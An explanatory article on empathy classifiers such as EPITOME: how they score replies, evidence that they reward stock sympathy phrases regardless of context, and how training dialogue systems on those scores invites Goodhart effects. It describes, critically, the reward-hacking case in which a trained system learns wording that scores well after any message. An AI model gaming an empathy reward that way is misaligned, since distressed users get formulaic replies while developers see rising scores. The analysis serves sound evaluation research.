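# Formulaic Sympathy Phrases and Empathy Classifier Scores

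## Empathy classifiers, stock phrases and generic questions

An empathy classifier is a model trained to rate the empathy in a written reply, usually given the message it answers as well. The rating is either a category, such as none, weak or strong, or a number on a short scale. Developers of chatbots, counselling tools and online support platforms use these classifiers because they can score thousands of replies in the time a person needs to score a few. The person whose message describes a situation or feeling is called the seeker. A classifier scores only the empathy expressed in the words of the reply, which can differ from perceived empathy, meaning how empathic human readers find the reply.

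Expressions like "I'm so sorry to hear that", "That must be hard" and "What happened?" appear in all kinds of sympathetic writing. They are polite, and people in distress often welcome them, but they fit almost any bad news, so a writer can use them without taking in anything the seeker said. This matters little in a single condolence card, but it matters more when a classifier rates such expressions highly and a developer then trains a dialogue system to score higher on that classifier.

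### EPITOME's three mechanisms

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a framework for rating empathy in text, along with a dataset and a classifier. Older empathy scales came mostly from face-to-face therapy, where raters can use a long session and tone of voice to judge empathy. The researchers worked with clinical psychologists to adapt those scales to short written exchanges between strangers on support forums. EPITOME divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms. Emotional reactions express the replier's own warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the seeker feels or is going through. Explorations are attempts to learn more about feelings and experiences the seeker has not stated.

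Each mechanism gets its own level: none (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The paper illustrates the levels with replies to one seeker who wrote "I am about to have an anxiety attack." A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or only states facts rates none on all three mechanisms. The weak and strong examples appear below, with the number of annotated exchanges at each level.

| Mechanism | Weak | Strong | Exchanges at weak / strong, of 10,143 |
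|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 3,844 / 609 |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 293 / 2,672 |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 871 / 1,535 |

Eight crowdworkers produced the labels after the team trained them by phone and gave them feedback on practice posts. They read messages from people seeking support, paired with replies, from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance. This was somewhat above the figure of about 0.60 reported in earlier projects on face-to-face therapy.

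The difference between a weak and a strong rating depends on the mechanism. For explorations, annotators followed a codebook to choose between no exploration, a generic one and a specific one. "What happened?" is the standard generic question, and it earns a 1. For emotional reactions, they decided whether the reply merely alluded to warmth or concern or mentioned it explicitly, regardless of whether it addressed the seeker's details. "I feel really sad for you" is therefore a strong emotional reaction to an anxiety attack, and it would be equally strong after a burglary or a divorce.

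Even for explorations, "specific" has a narrower meaning in the codebook than in ordinary speech. A strong exploration names the feeling or experience that the replier wants to hear about. "Are you feeling alone right now?" qualifies because it names loneliness, even though the seeker never mentioned being alone and the same question could follow hundreds of other messages. A reply can therefore meet the written definition of the top level on every mechanism with sentences written in advance, however well a machine applies the definitions.

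### How the classifier arrives at a level

Sharma and colleagues trained three separate networks of identical design, one for each mechanism. Each network contains two encoders, which are copies of the language model RoBERTa. One encoder turns the seeker's message into a list of vectors, one vector per word or word fragment, and the other does the same for the reply. An attention step then connects the two lists. For every position in the reply, the network computes how strongly it relates to each position in the seeker's message and takes a correspondingly weighted average of the seeker's vectors. In symbols, with $\mathbf{e}^{(S)}$ for the encoded message and $\mathbf{e}^{(R)}$ for the encoded reply:

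$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{e}^{(R)}\,{\mathbf{e}^{(S)}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\mathbf{e}^{(S)}, \qquad \mathbf{h} = \mathbf{e}^{(R)} + \mathbf{a}$$

Here $d = 768$ is the length of each vector, and the softmax turns the raw relatedness scores into weights that sum to one. The sum $\mathbf{h}$ represents the reply with information from the seeker's message mixed in. A final layer predicts the level, 0, 1 or 2, from the first vector in $\mathbf{h}$, which summarizes the whole reply. A parallel layer marks the words that justify the level, because annotators had also highlighted those words.

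The network can use the seeker's message, but its calculations don't require it to. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) reported in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* that a simple model that does not use the seeker's message performs comparably to earlier systems on standard benchmarks.

On exchanges held back from training, the classifier agreed with the human label about 80 per cent of the time for emotional reactions and between 84 and 93 per cent for the other two mechanisms. These figures slightly overstate its ability, because most replies on support forums show no empathy of a given kind. In the TalkLife test set, 79 per cent of replies are rated "none" on interpretations, so a program that always answered "none" would score 79 per cent, against the classifier's 87.5. Macro-F1, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, is a fairer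 measure, and the classifier scored between 63 and 74 out of 100 on it.

Weak interpretation is the rarest label, with 293 examples in the dataset, so a classifier has little data for learning to distinguish "I understand how you feel" from a reply that expresses a specific understanding. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained the EPITOME design on the Reddit exchanges and found that the interpretations network predicted the weak level for none of 617 test items. In practice, the network labels every reply as none or strong, so it loses the distinction between a stock phrase and specific understanding.

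A score's meaning depends partly on how researchers calculate it and how much text the classifier processes. Researchers often combine the three levels into one figure, either by adding them up (Sharma and colleagues report totals out of 6) or, as Jisun does, by averaging the levels weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each. The code released with *Empathy in Text-based Mental Health Support* (2020) has a default limit of 64 tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly fifty English words. Chatbots routinely write more than that, so by default the classifier scores only the first part of their replies.

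### Two replies to one message

Suppose a seeker writes: "My father's surgery was postponed again and I have to tell my kids tonight." Consider two replies.

Reply A: "I'm so sorry to hear that. How are you feeling?"

Reply B: "Another delay, and now you have to explain it to the children. What have they been told so far?"

Reply A would also fit if the seeker had lost a job, failed an exam, found the dog dead or broken off an engagement. Reply B would fit none of these situations because it presupposes that something has been put off before, that children are about to hear of it, and that it is unclear how much they already know. A reader could reconstruct much of the seeker's message from reply B alone, but could infer from reply A only that something bad had happened.

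A reply's specificity is the degree to which it depends on the details of the seeker's message. "I'm so sorry about the surgery" is more specific than "I'm so sorry to hear that" and less specific than reply B. A stock phrase is a fixed expression of sympathy or understanding that could follow almost any bad news unchanged, such as the first sentence of reply A. A generic question invites the seeker to say more but uses nothing they said, such as the second sentence of reply A or "What happened?" Neither is a fault in itself, and "How are you feeling?" may be exactly the right thing to ask a friend, but it gives a human reader or a classifier no evidence that the writer understood the message.

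A response template is harder to spot, since its wording can be quite specific. A third reply might read: "Another postponement would wear anyone down. Having to tell your kids tonight makes it heavier. You could start with what the hospital has confirmed." A reply to a seeker who was laid off might read: "Losing a job with no warning would shake anyone. Having to tell your partner makes it heavier. You could start with what the severance covers." Each reply mentions the seeker's circumstances and wouldn't fit the other seeker, but both validate the feeling, paraphrase the situation and give advice, in that order. A template in this sense is a pattern across many replies, so nobody can detect it from one reply, and neither can a classifier that scores replies one at a time. Reply B would also follow a template if its author always paraphrased and then asked a question.

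The 2020 EPITOME paper assigns no level to "I'm so sorry to hear that", so these ratings of replies A and B come from reading its codebook by hand, not from running a classifier. In their error analysis, Sharma and colleagues treat "Sorry to hear that!" as an expression of emotion that the model should have caught. The phrase states the replier's own feeling, so a strong rating seems more likely than a weak one. "How are you feeling?" is a generic exploration, so it rates weak. Reply A contains no interpretation, so its total is 2 or 3.

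Reply B doesn't mention the replier's feelings, so its emotional-reactions level is none. The codebook lists paraphrase as a way to communicate understanding, so the reply's paraphrase of the situation counts toward interpretations and plausibly reaches strong. Its question is specific but is about the children, and annotators were to credit only questions about the seeker's own feelings and experiences. A generous annotator would give the question a 2 and a strict one a 0, making the reply's total 4 or 2.

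So the full framework does not simply score the formula higher, and on a generous reading it scores the specific reply higher. On emotional reactions alone, however, reply A leads by one or two levels.

### What people do with the score

Sharma and colleagues intended the classifier to help give feedback to human volunteers. They applied it to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife and found an average total score of 1.09 out of 6, with no sign that volunteers improved over the years. They then gave three computer science students, none with counselling training, the classifier's levels for some low-scoring replies and written suggestions for improving them. The students' rewrites raised the average score from 0.8 to 3.0. The sample feedback in the paper recommends actual wording, including "This must be terrible" and "I am feeling sorry for you". This was sound advice for raising the score, and a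 volunteer could follow it without rereading the seeker's post.

Since then, researchers have used these scores mainly to evaluate dialogue systems, to label or filter training data, and to reward models during training.

Evaluation is the most common use of empathy classifiers. A developer generates replies with several systems, scores them all and reports the averages. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, compared 18 empathy tasks, including EPITOME, and classed EPITOME's three mechanisms as abstractions of empathy. Annotators rate each mechanism as none, weak or strong, so the label doesn't show what the replier did. A paraphrase of the seeker's situation and a story about the replier's own panic attacks can both be labelled strong interpretation. Lahnala and colleagues found that training on tasks whose labels name concrete components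 of empathy, such as particular counselling behaviours, carried over better to other empathy tasks. EPITOME at least scores its three mechanisms separately. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 systems and complained that studies tend to rely on a single empathy score that others cannot reproduce.

Papers still report EPITOME scores as headline results. In *RE-LLM*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) built a language model that takes in speech and picks up emotion from the speaker's voice, and they measured its empathy with the published EPITOME classifier. On recordings of speakers reading the same sentences in several emotional tones, the model averaged 1.847 out of 2 on emotional reactions and 1.206 on explorations, against 1.730 and 1.098 for the strongest comparable speech model. They do not report scores for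 interpretations, the mechanism closest to understanding. They describe emotional reactions as the measure researchers cite most often, and reply A beats reply B on that measure.

Their exploration scores had a mean of 1.206 and a standard deviation of 0.954. If each reply received a whole-number level of 0, 1 or 2, these figures imply that about 5 per cent of replies scored 1, the weak level, where generic questions belong. The rest scored 0 (none) or 2 (strong). The averages alone don't show whether the model rarely asked generic questions or the classifier seldom uses the weak level here, as Jisun found for interpretations.

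Some researchers keep EPITOME's definitions but replace the classifier with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate replies. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) uses this method to rate therapists, with a prompt that defines generic questions as weak and explicitly stated emotions as strong. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports LLM-assigned EPITOME scores for 237 conversations with three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, to confirm that the version designed to be unempathetic was. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), several studies have used EPITOME to measure empathy in text.

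Other rubrics treat stock phrases differently. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), the LLM judge's instructions assign "generic sympathy" a 2 out of 5 and reserve the top score for emotionally precise replies. The first sentence of reply A would score low on this rubric but high on EPITOME's emotional reactions. Two papers can therefore both report a gain in empathy while measuring nearly opposite things.

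Classifier scores are less visible to readers when they are used to prepare training data. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran the EPITOME classifier over 3.33 million TalkLife exchanges. They used the labels for a first round of training of PARTNER, a system that rewrites replies to make them more empathic. Human annotators had labelled only about ten thousand exchanges, so nearly all of PARTNER's labels came from the classifier and included its errors. Scores can also be used to filter out weaker training examples. *Efficient-Empathy* (2024) reports keeping 23,862 of 40,250 training dialogues (59 per cent), using scores for sensibility and rationality instead of EPITOME levels. It also reports that models trained on the smaller set outperformed earlier systems.

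In the third use, the classifier's score serves as a reward during training, called a classifier reward. The system writes a reply, the classifier scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. PARTNER's reward was based on EPITOME levels. *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (2023) describes a chatbot for a self-administered psychotherapy that was rewarded with the raw output of a classifier for its "highly empathetic" category. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses level matching, in which the reward is greatest when a reply has the same EPITOME levels as a human reference reply, whether high or low.

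PARTNER also used the same classifier to measure success automatically. Its designers pointed out that a rewriter might seem to "solve" the task by turning every reply into "That must have been really hard for you". Such replies would not be specific to any seeker, and millions of them would make the whole platform less varied. The designers therefore added rewards for specificity, fluency and diversity, and also used human evaluators.

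Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize the measure itself. This can happen with an empathy score, which is a proxy for something harder to measure. The score may rank forum volunteers' replies quite well but fail on replies from a system that has learned to write for a high score.

Does a dialogue system trained with its empathy-classifier score as the reward learn to answer what the seeker wrote, or to use wording that scores well after any message?

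## Why a stock phrase earns a high score from the classifier

A trained system can earn high scores with the same phrases after any message if the classifier's score depends on the reply's wording and hardly changes with the seeker's message. A classifier is context-blind if its score barely changes when someone swaps or removes that message. Researchers have looked for context-blindness by training models that never receive the message and by altering the input to a finished classifier.

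### Predicting the label from the reply alone

The earliest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who designed EPITOME. They retrained their networks without the encoder for the seeker's message, so that each network had only the reply as input. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across the three mechanisms and two forums. Macro-F1 fell by 0.2 to 4.2 points in five of the six comparisons and by 8.0 points in the sixth, explorations on Reddit. That last drop is based on very few examples. Reddit supplied only 104 weak explorations, so about 21 were in the test set, and changing a handful of those predictions shifts macro-F1 substantially.

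Sharma and colleagues counted the message among the most useful parts of their model, mainly because it helped the network mark the words that justify a level. Its benefit for predicting the levels themselves is small and inconsistent. On Reddit, a variant that joined the message to the reply without the attention step had a macro-F1 of 52.7 for emotional reactions, compared with 71.5 for the network with no message.

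In 2023 Lee and colleagues went further and built a much simpler model that uses no message by design. It works from the passages that EPITOME's annotators had highlighted in the training replies as evidence of each mechanism. To score a new reply, the model splits it into sentences and converts each sentence into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It then records the closest match between any sentence in the reply and any highlighted passage:

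$$\mathrm{MM}_c(R)=\max_{r\in R,\; z\in Z_c}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\mathrm{BERT}(r),\,\mathrm{BERT}(z)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the set of sentences in the reply, $Z_c$ is the set of highlighted passages for mechanism $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two vectors are. This gives each reply three numbers, one per mechanism. A small additive model learns a curve for each number and sums the curves to get a level. To mark the words that justify the level, the model highlights every sentence whose similarity to at least one passage exceeds 0.7.

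This formula doesn't use the seeker's message, so Reply A, "I'm so sorry to hear that. How are you feeling?", gets the same three numbers whether the seeker wrote about a postponed operation or announced a wedding. Reply B, which mentions the children and the delay, probably resembles few of the highlighted passages because few forum volunteers were replying to someone in that situation.

Lee and colleagues compared their model with the published EPITOME results for Reddit. The last column below gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

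| Mechanism | Measure | EPITOME network | Reply-only model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Accuracy | 79.4 | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| | Macro-F1 | 74.5 | 59.5 | 26.6 |
| | Marking the justifying words (token F1) | 53.6 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| Interpretations | Accuracy | 84.0 | 92.7 | 54.6 |
| | Macro-F1 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 23.5 |
| | Marking the justifying words (token F1) | 57.4 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
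| Explorations | Accuracy | 92.6 | 95.3 | 83.9 |
| | Macro-F1 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 30.4 |
| | Marking the justifying words (token F1) | 71.6 | 86.9 | 84.5 |

The reply-only model has the higher accuracy on all three mechanisms. Its macro-F1 is about the same on interpretations, but 15 points lower on emotional reactions and 11 points lower on explorations. High accuracy with low macro-F1 usually means that a model does poorly on a rare level. A model that never gets one of three levels right can't exceed a macro-F1 of 66.7, and the reply-only model scores below that on every mechanism. The most likely explanation is that similarity to known phrases is a good guide to whether annotators found any empathy in a reply, but a poor guide to the rarest level, which on Reddit is strong for emotional reactions and weak for the other two mechanisms.

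At marking the justifying words, Lee and colleagues' reply-only model beat the EPITOME network by 16.7 points on emotional reactions and 15.4 on explorations. But always choosing the most common answer also beats that network on both, and the reply-only model is only two or three points better than that. Most replies contain nothing to highlight, so a program that highlights nothing is right most of the time. The comparison also mixes test sets. The EPITOME figures match those in the 2020 paper, while Lee and colleagues averaged ten random splits of their own because no official split exists. The result is stronger evidence that a model can do well on the benchmark without the message than that the simpler model is superior.

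They then asked how many example passages the model really needed. They dropped passages step by step, keeping those that most often produced a match during testing, until three remained for each mechanism:

- Emotional reactions: "I know how you feel.", "I'm sorry." and "I feel you."
- Interpretations: "I feel the same way.", "I know how you feel." and "I understand how you feel."
- Explorations: "Why?", "What happened?" and "Why do you feel like that?"

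With only these sentences, the model scored as well as or better than the EPITOME network at marking spans of justifying words for some mechanisms. All of the sentences are stock phrases or generic questions. Lee and colleagues chose them by looking at the test data, and they warn that the result may not hold beyond this dataset. The result describes which phrases dominate the Reddit test replies.

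Such a model would be unsuitable for deployment. Lee and colleagues expect it to confuse "What's the matter?" with "What's the matter with you?", and it cannot recognize sarcasm.

### Stock phrases in unrelated dialogues

The benchmark doesn't require the message, but the EPITOME network might still use it. Lee and colleagues tested this by inserting the nine sentences into conversations where they didn't belong. They took 1,000 random conversations from PersonaChat, in which strangers chat while playing assigned characters, and 1,000 from the Ubuntu Dialogue corpus, in which people troubleshoot a computer operating system. For each mechanism, they inserted one of its three sentences into the reply and ran the network. They considered most of the resulting replies nonsensical and unempathetic, so a classifier that used the context should have rated most of them "none".

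| Mechanism | PersonaChat replies labelled empathic, of 1,000 | Ubuntu replies labelled empathic, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 997 | 992 |
| Explorations | 969 | 994 |
| Interpretations | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations, always inserting "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

For emotional reactions and explorations, one short sentence was nearly always enough for an empathic label. The figures for interpretations are lower because the three sentences got different results. If Lee and colleagues used each sentence about a third of the time, then "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel" got an empathic label in roughly 55 per cent of the PersonaChat replies and 17 per cent of the Ubuntu replies. "I understand how you feel" belongs to the rare weak level of interpretation, which may be why the network so often rated it as "none". The gap between the two corpora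 also means that the surrounding text affected the result for these two sentences. The influence could have come from the rest of the reply or the other speaker's message, since both differed between the corpora.

Lee and colleagues give no control figures for the same dialogues without the inserted sentence, so the classifier may already have counted some replies as empathic. This matters most for explorations, because people ask many questions when getting acquainted or diagnosing a fault. Sharma and colleagues found that their network sometimes misclassified other questions, such as "Do you want to talk?", as explorations of the seeker's feelings. The missing control matters less for emotional reactions, because technical support rarely contains anything like sympathy.

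Some insertions also made more sense than others. "What happened?" is a reasonable question for someone whose computer won't start, and "I'm sorry" is ordinary politeness. EPITOME's annotators would presumably still have rated "What happened?" as "none" there, since it asks about a machine and not about feelings, but the network's mistake is more understandable in that case than when it classified "I feel the same way" as empathic in 989 of 1,000 replies about Ubuntu.

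Lee and colleagues studied only one benchmark and one classifier because they knew of no other dialogue dataset that grades the empathy of individual replies. Lahnala and colleagues later trained their own models on EPITOME with the seeker's message included. They repeated the warning that such models tend to ignore the seeker's message, but did not test for this.

The table also counts both weak and strong ratings as "yes", so it doesn't show which rating an inserted phrase received. Other evidence conflicts. Sharma and colleagues include "I'm sorry" among the strong emotional reactions in their sample rewrites, which agrees with a literal reading of the codebook. But annotators rated 899 Reddit replies weak and only 148 strong. If "I'm sorry" is as common in forum replies as the list of three sentences suggests, many of those apologies must have received a weak rating.

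A stock phrase can score well without reaching the top level. "I'm sorry. What happened?" would total 2 even if both sentences were rated weak, nearly double the TalkLife average of 1.09. Some fixed expressions, such as "This must be terrifying", count as strong by definition, and Sharma and colleagues found that their network also wrongly rated replies such as "You are not alone" as strong. But the network sometimes missed "Sorry to hear that!" when a long string of instructions followed it, so a phrase seems to count for less when the rest of the reply is about something else.

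### Removing the message, and matching the warmth

Jisun kept the replies fixed and removed only the message, whereas inserting a phrase changes both the reply and its context. The test was a side check in a study of whether adjusting a language model's internal activations can make it more empathic. To check that the classifier could detect differences in empathy at all, Jisun had three language models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) each answer 40 emotional prompts and 40 neutral ones, most of them factual questions. A retrained EPITOME classifier then scored the answers for emotional reactions.

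The classifier clearly separated the two groups of answers. Cohen's $d$, the distance between two averages in standard deviations, was 3.5 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen and 4.8 for Gemma. The prompts could have caused this separation, because the classifier receives them too and an emotional prompt is easy to tell from a factual one. Jisun therefore replaced every prompt with the same placeholder text and scored the answers again. The separations were now 3.6, 3.1 and 4.5, and the results were stable with a second placeholder, so the score for emotional reactions came from the text of the replies.

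This comparison is cleaner than the insertion test, but it is an easy one. Language models tend to answer a person in distress with sympathy and a factual question with facts, so a human reader could also sort the replies without seeing the prompts. The result shows that the classifier was not rewarding the emotional prompt itself. It is less informative about harder cases, such as two sympathetic replies when only one fits what the seeker wrote.

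Jisun's next test came closer to that case. It used 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair opened and closed with the same warm sentences, but the middle of one named the seeker's particular experience, while the middle of the other acknowledged the situation in general terms. A classifier that detects understanding should score the first reply higher on interpretations and give both about the same score on emotional reactions.

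The emotional-reactions scores stayed close, 0.09 apart on the 0-to-2 scale. The interpretations score was on average only 0.12 higher for the more understanding reply, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$). The more understanding reply scored higher in 11 of 16 pairs, but the scores were clearly separated only in the few pairs with the starkest contrast. This network never chose the weak level on held-out data, so it had no middle grade for a general acknowledgement.

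With only sixteen pairs, the test would miss an effect as large as the one Jisun measured more than half the time, so the result neither demonstrates that the classifier is sensitive nor rules it out. One person wrote all the pairs, following a single idea of what understanding looks like, and a small panel of volunteers did no better than chance at ordering similar pairs. The classifier may therefore have missed a distinction that the texts conveyed only faintly. Still, training responds to differences in score, and naming the seeker's experience in these replies raised the score only slightly and unreliably.

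In the same study's main experiment, Jisun computed the direction in each model's internal activations that separates exchanges with strong emotional reactions from exchanges with none, then added that direction while the model wrote. The emotional-reactions score rose by 0.29 for Qwen, 0.11 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma. The interpretations score fell by 0.12 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama, and didn't change reliably for Gemma. Jisun points out that a classifier trained on emotional-reaction labels gives higher scores to added emotional language, and that only human readers could determine whether the replies had become more empathic or just more emotional in tone.

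### How cue phrases enter the training data

EPITOME's annotators read both the post and the reply, so a network trained on their labels could in principle have learned to use both. But the data contained few examples that would teach it to. Every exchange comes from a support forum, where people reply to posts that usually describe some kind of trouble. Annotators would rarely have seen "I'm sorry" in reply to a post about a promotion, so they had few occasions to give the same words different levels depending on the post.

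Information theory has a measure for how much the message adds. Let $Y$ be the level, $S$ the seeker's message and $R$ the reply. Then

$$I(Y;S\mid R)=H(Y\mid R)-H(Y\mid R,S)$$

where $H(Y\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the level that remains once the reply is known, and $H(Y\mid R,S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once both texts are known. If the difference is close to zero, a network can predict the labels almost as well from the reply alone, and training puts almost no pressure on it to consult the message. Retraining EPITOME without the message was, in effect, a rough estimate of this quantity. The estimate applies only to matched forum exchanges. In a collection that paired the same replies with the wrong messages, and had people label the pairs afresh, the message could matter a great deal.

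The words that annotators highlighted as evidence for each level reinforce the tendency, because they come only from the reply. In "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", for example, the evidence for a strong interpretation is "That must be terrible", and the annotation doesn't link that phrase to what the seeker found terrible. But leaving the highlighting task out of training changed the predicted levels only modestly, so the labels probably matter more than the highlighting.

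Other datasets get their cue phrases more directly. In *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, Welivita and Pu (2020) label what listeners do when they respond to someone's feelings. They used EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,856 conversations written by paid crowdworkers who were told to show empathy as listeners. An expert labelled 521 listener sentences by hand, and the researchers derived 15 intents from them, including questioning, acknowledging, consoling and sympathizing.

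The expert considered what came before each sentence, so "I hope they find a vaccine soon" counts as encouraging after something positive and as consoling after something negative. Because 521 sentences are too few to train a classifier, Welivita and Pu searched the remaining conversations for words and phrases typical of the eight most frequent intents. They searched for "i'm sorry", "sorry to hear", "oh no", "bless you" and "deepest sympathy" to find sympathizing, and for question words and auxiliary verbs in sentences ending with a question mark to find questioning. The phrases for agreeing included "i understand".

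Welivita and Pu trained and tested their classifier on 31,792 sentences, spread equally over 32 emotions, eight intents and a neutral category, or about 775 sentences each. The expert had labelled only about 28 sentences as sympathizing, so more than 95 per cent of the examples in that category must have come from the phrase search. A classifier trained on them can do well by learning the search terms.

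The test set wouldn't expose this, because it contained about 79 sentences per category and most of the sympathizing ones must also have come from the search. The reported accuracy of 65.9 per cent across all 41 categories therefore partly measures how well the classifier recovers the phrases that Welivita and Pu searched for. They note that searching for typical phrases may have made the classifier less robust. It also works on single sentences, so it can't distinguish similar sentences whose label depends on context.

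Labels of this kind were later applied to larger collections. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) describes training a classifier by the same method, on about 7,000 listener sentences labelled by intent, and using it to select the million most emotional dialogues from film and television subtitles. In *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues*, Welivita, Xie and Pu (2020) used a classifier with 65 per cent accuracy to assign emotions and intents to a million film dialogues. These labels are not EPITOME scores, and an intent label identifies a conversational move without rating its empathy. But a developer who trains a dialogue system on such data, or measures empathy by counting sympathizing sentences, depends on a classifier whose sympathy label was originally based largely on a list of phrases.

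### When wording is evidence of empathy

A classifier can reasonably ignore the seeker's message if the reply's wording already indicates how the replier responded to it, and on a support forum the wording usually does. A volunteer who writes "I'm so sorry, that must be terrifying" has normally read the post and chosen to react to it, while someone who skimmed it is more likely to post a tip or a joke. The accuracy of the reply-only model supports this defence, because the annotators had both texts and the model could still mostly predict their labels from the reply alone.

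Seekers also tend to respond better to replies with higher scores. In the TalkLife exchanges that Sharma and colleagues scored, replies with strong empathy received 45 per cent more likes from seekers than replies with none. Seekers were 79 per cent more likely to follow a volunteer within a day of a reply that scored at least 1 in total than after one that scored 0. Strong explorations, however, received 44 per cent fewer likes but 47 per cent more replies, as one might expect of questions. These are correlations, and kind volunteers may do many other things that seekers like. But they are consistent with wording being a fair indication of empathy among people who write without the score in mind.

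The defence depends on who is writing, and why. Suppose the question is whether a replier paid attention to the message, and the evidence is a stock phrase. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{attentive}\mid\text{phrase})}{P(\text{inattentive}\mid\text{phrase})}=\frac{P(\text{phrase}\mid\text{attentive})}{P(\text{phrase}\mid\text{inattentive})}\times\frac{P(\text{attentive})}{P(\text{inattentive})}$$

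Suppose, as an invented example, that half the volunteers on a forum are attentive, and that attentive volunteers use the phrase in 40 per cent of their replies while inattentive ones use it in 10 per cent. Four out of five replies containing the phrase then come from attentive volunteers, so it is reasonable for a classifier to score the phrase highly.

Suppose the writers learn that the phrase raises their score, and all of them start using it every time. The fraction becomes 1, and the phrase no longer shows who paid attention. The classifier still gives the phrase the same score because it learned the old relationship and nobody has retrained it. Its accuracy on the original test set is also unchanged, so the benchmark doesn't reveal the problem.

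The insertion test is a small version of this change. A program inserted the phrases into the PersonaChat and Ubuntu dialogues, so nobody had chosen them in response to anyone's feelings, but the classifier still scored them as if someone had.

People can make the same change on purpose. One student who rewrote replies using the classifier's feedback started with "Try mindful meditation which can control anxiety", a reply to someone whose mood had swung within an hour. The rewrite opens with "That's something Ive struggled with too", says that it "really pains me" to hear of the seeker's trouble, and asks whether the seeker has considered meditation. Sharma and colleagues present that last question as an improvement in explorations, although it gives the same advice phrased as a question. The statement about the student's own struggles counts toward interpretations whether or not it is true.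 The warmer reply may well be better here, but the score would have risen just as much if the student had copied the sentences from an earlier rewrite.

Lee and colleagues suggest adding test cases that a model can't solve from the reply alone, such as "That's terrible, I'm sorry" in answer to "I got promoted!". They also recommend using their reply-only model as a baseline to measure how much a new classifier gains from context. Both would reveal a classifier that ignores context, but the promotion example tests only whether the reply suits good or bad news. A classifier could learn to reject condolences for a promotion and still give "I'm so sorry to hear that" the same score after any bad news.

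## How optimizing the score favours the stock phrase

A classifier that gives "I'm so sorry to hear that" the same score after any bad news has a weakness, but it does harm only if training exploits it. The argument that training would do so has four premises:

1. The score follows the wording of the reply.
2. The same wording scores well in every conversation.
3. Training is strong enough to find that wording and make it more frequent.
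4. People value something that the score omits.

The conclusion is that, as training continues, the score rises while what people value stalls or falls.

The insertion and placeholder tests support the claims about wording and context well for emotional reactions and less well for interpretations. The claim about people needs to be more precise, because a score can omit something and still be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a score equals the true value plus a constant. Such a score is wrong about every reply but still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top-scoring reply does no harm. The argument therefore holds only if the score ranks a stock reply above one that people would prefer.

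Whether optimizing for EPITOME scores favours the stock phrase depends on what the developer rewards. Of the two replies about the postponed surgery, the stock reply scores higher on emotional reactions but not reliably higher in total, so rewarding only emotional reactions is more likely to favour it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two predictions: the law is weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

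### The best policy under a penalty

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible reply. If training maximizes only the score, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring reply, or shares it among replies that tie for the top score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Even with a perfect score for condolences, the model would write only the highest-scoring one, unless several tied.

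Developers usually counter this by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. For a seeker's message $x$, let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes reply $y$, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the trained model's probability, and let $r(x,y)$ be the classifier's score. Training then tries to maximize

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

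The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives $r=\beta(\log p^*-\log p_0+\log Z)$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the $p_0$ terms and leaves

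$$J(p)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p^*(y\mid x)}$$

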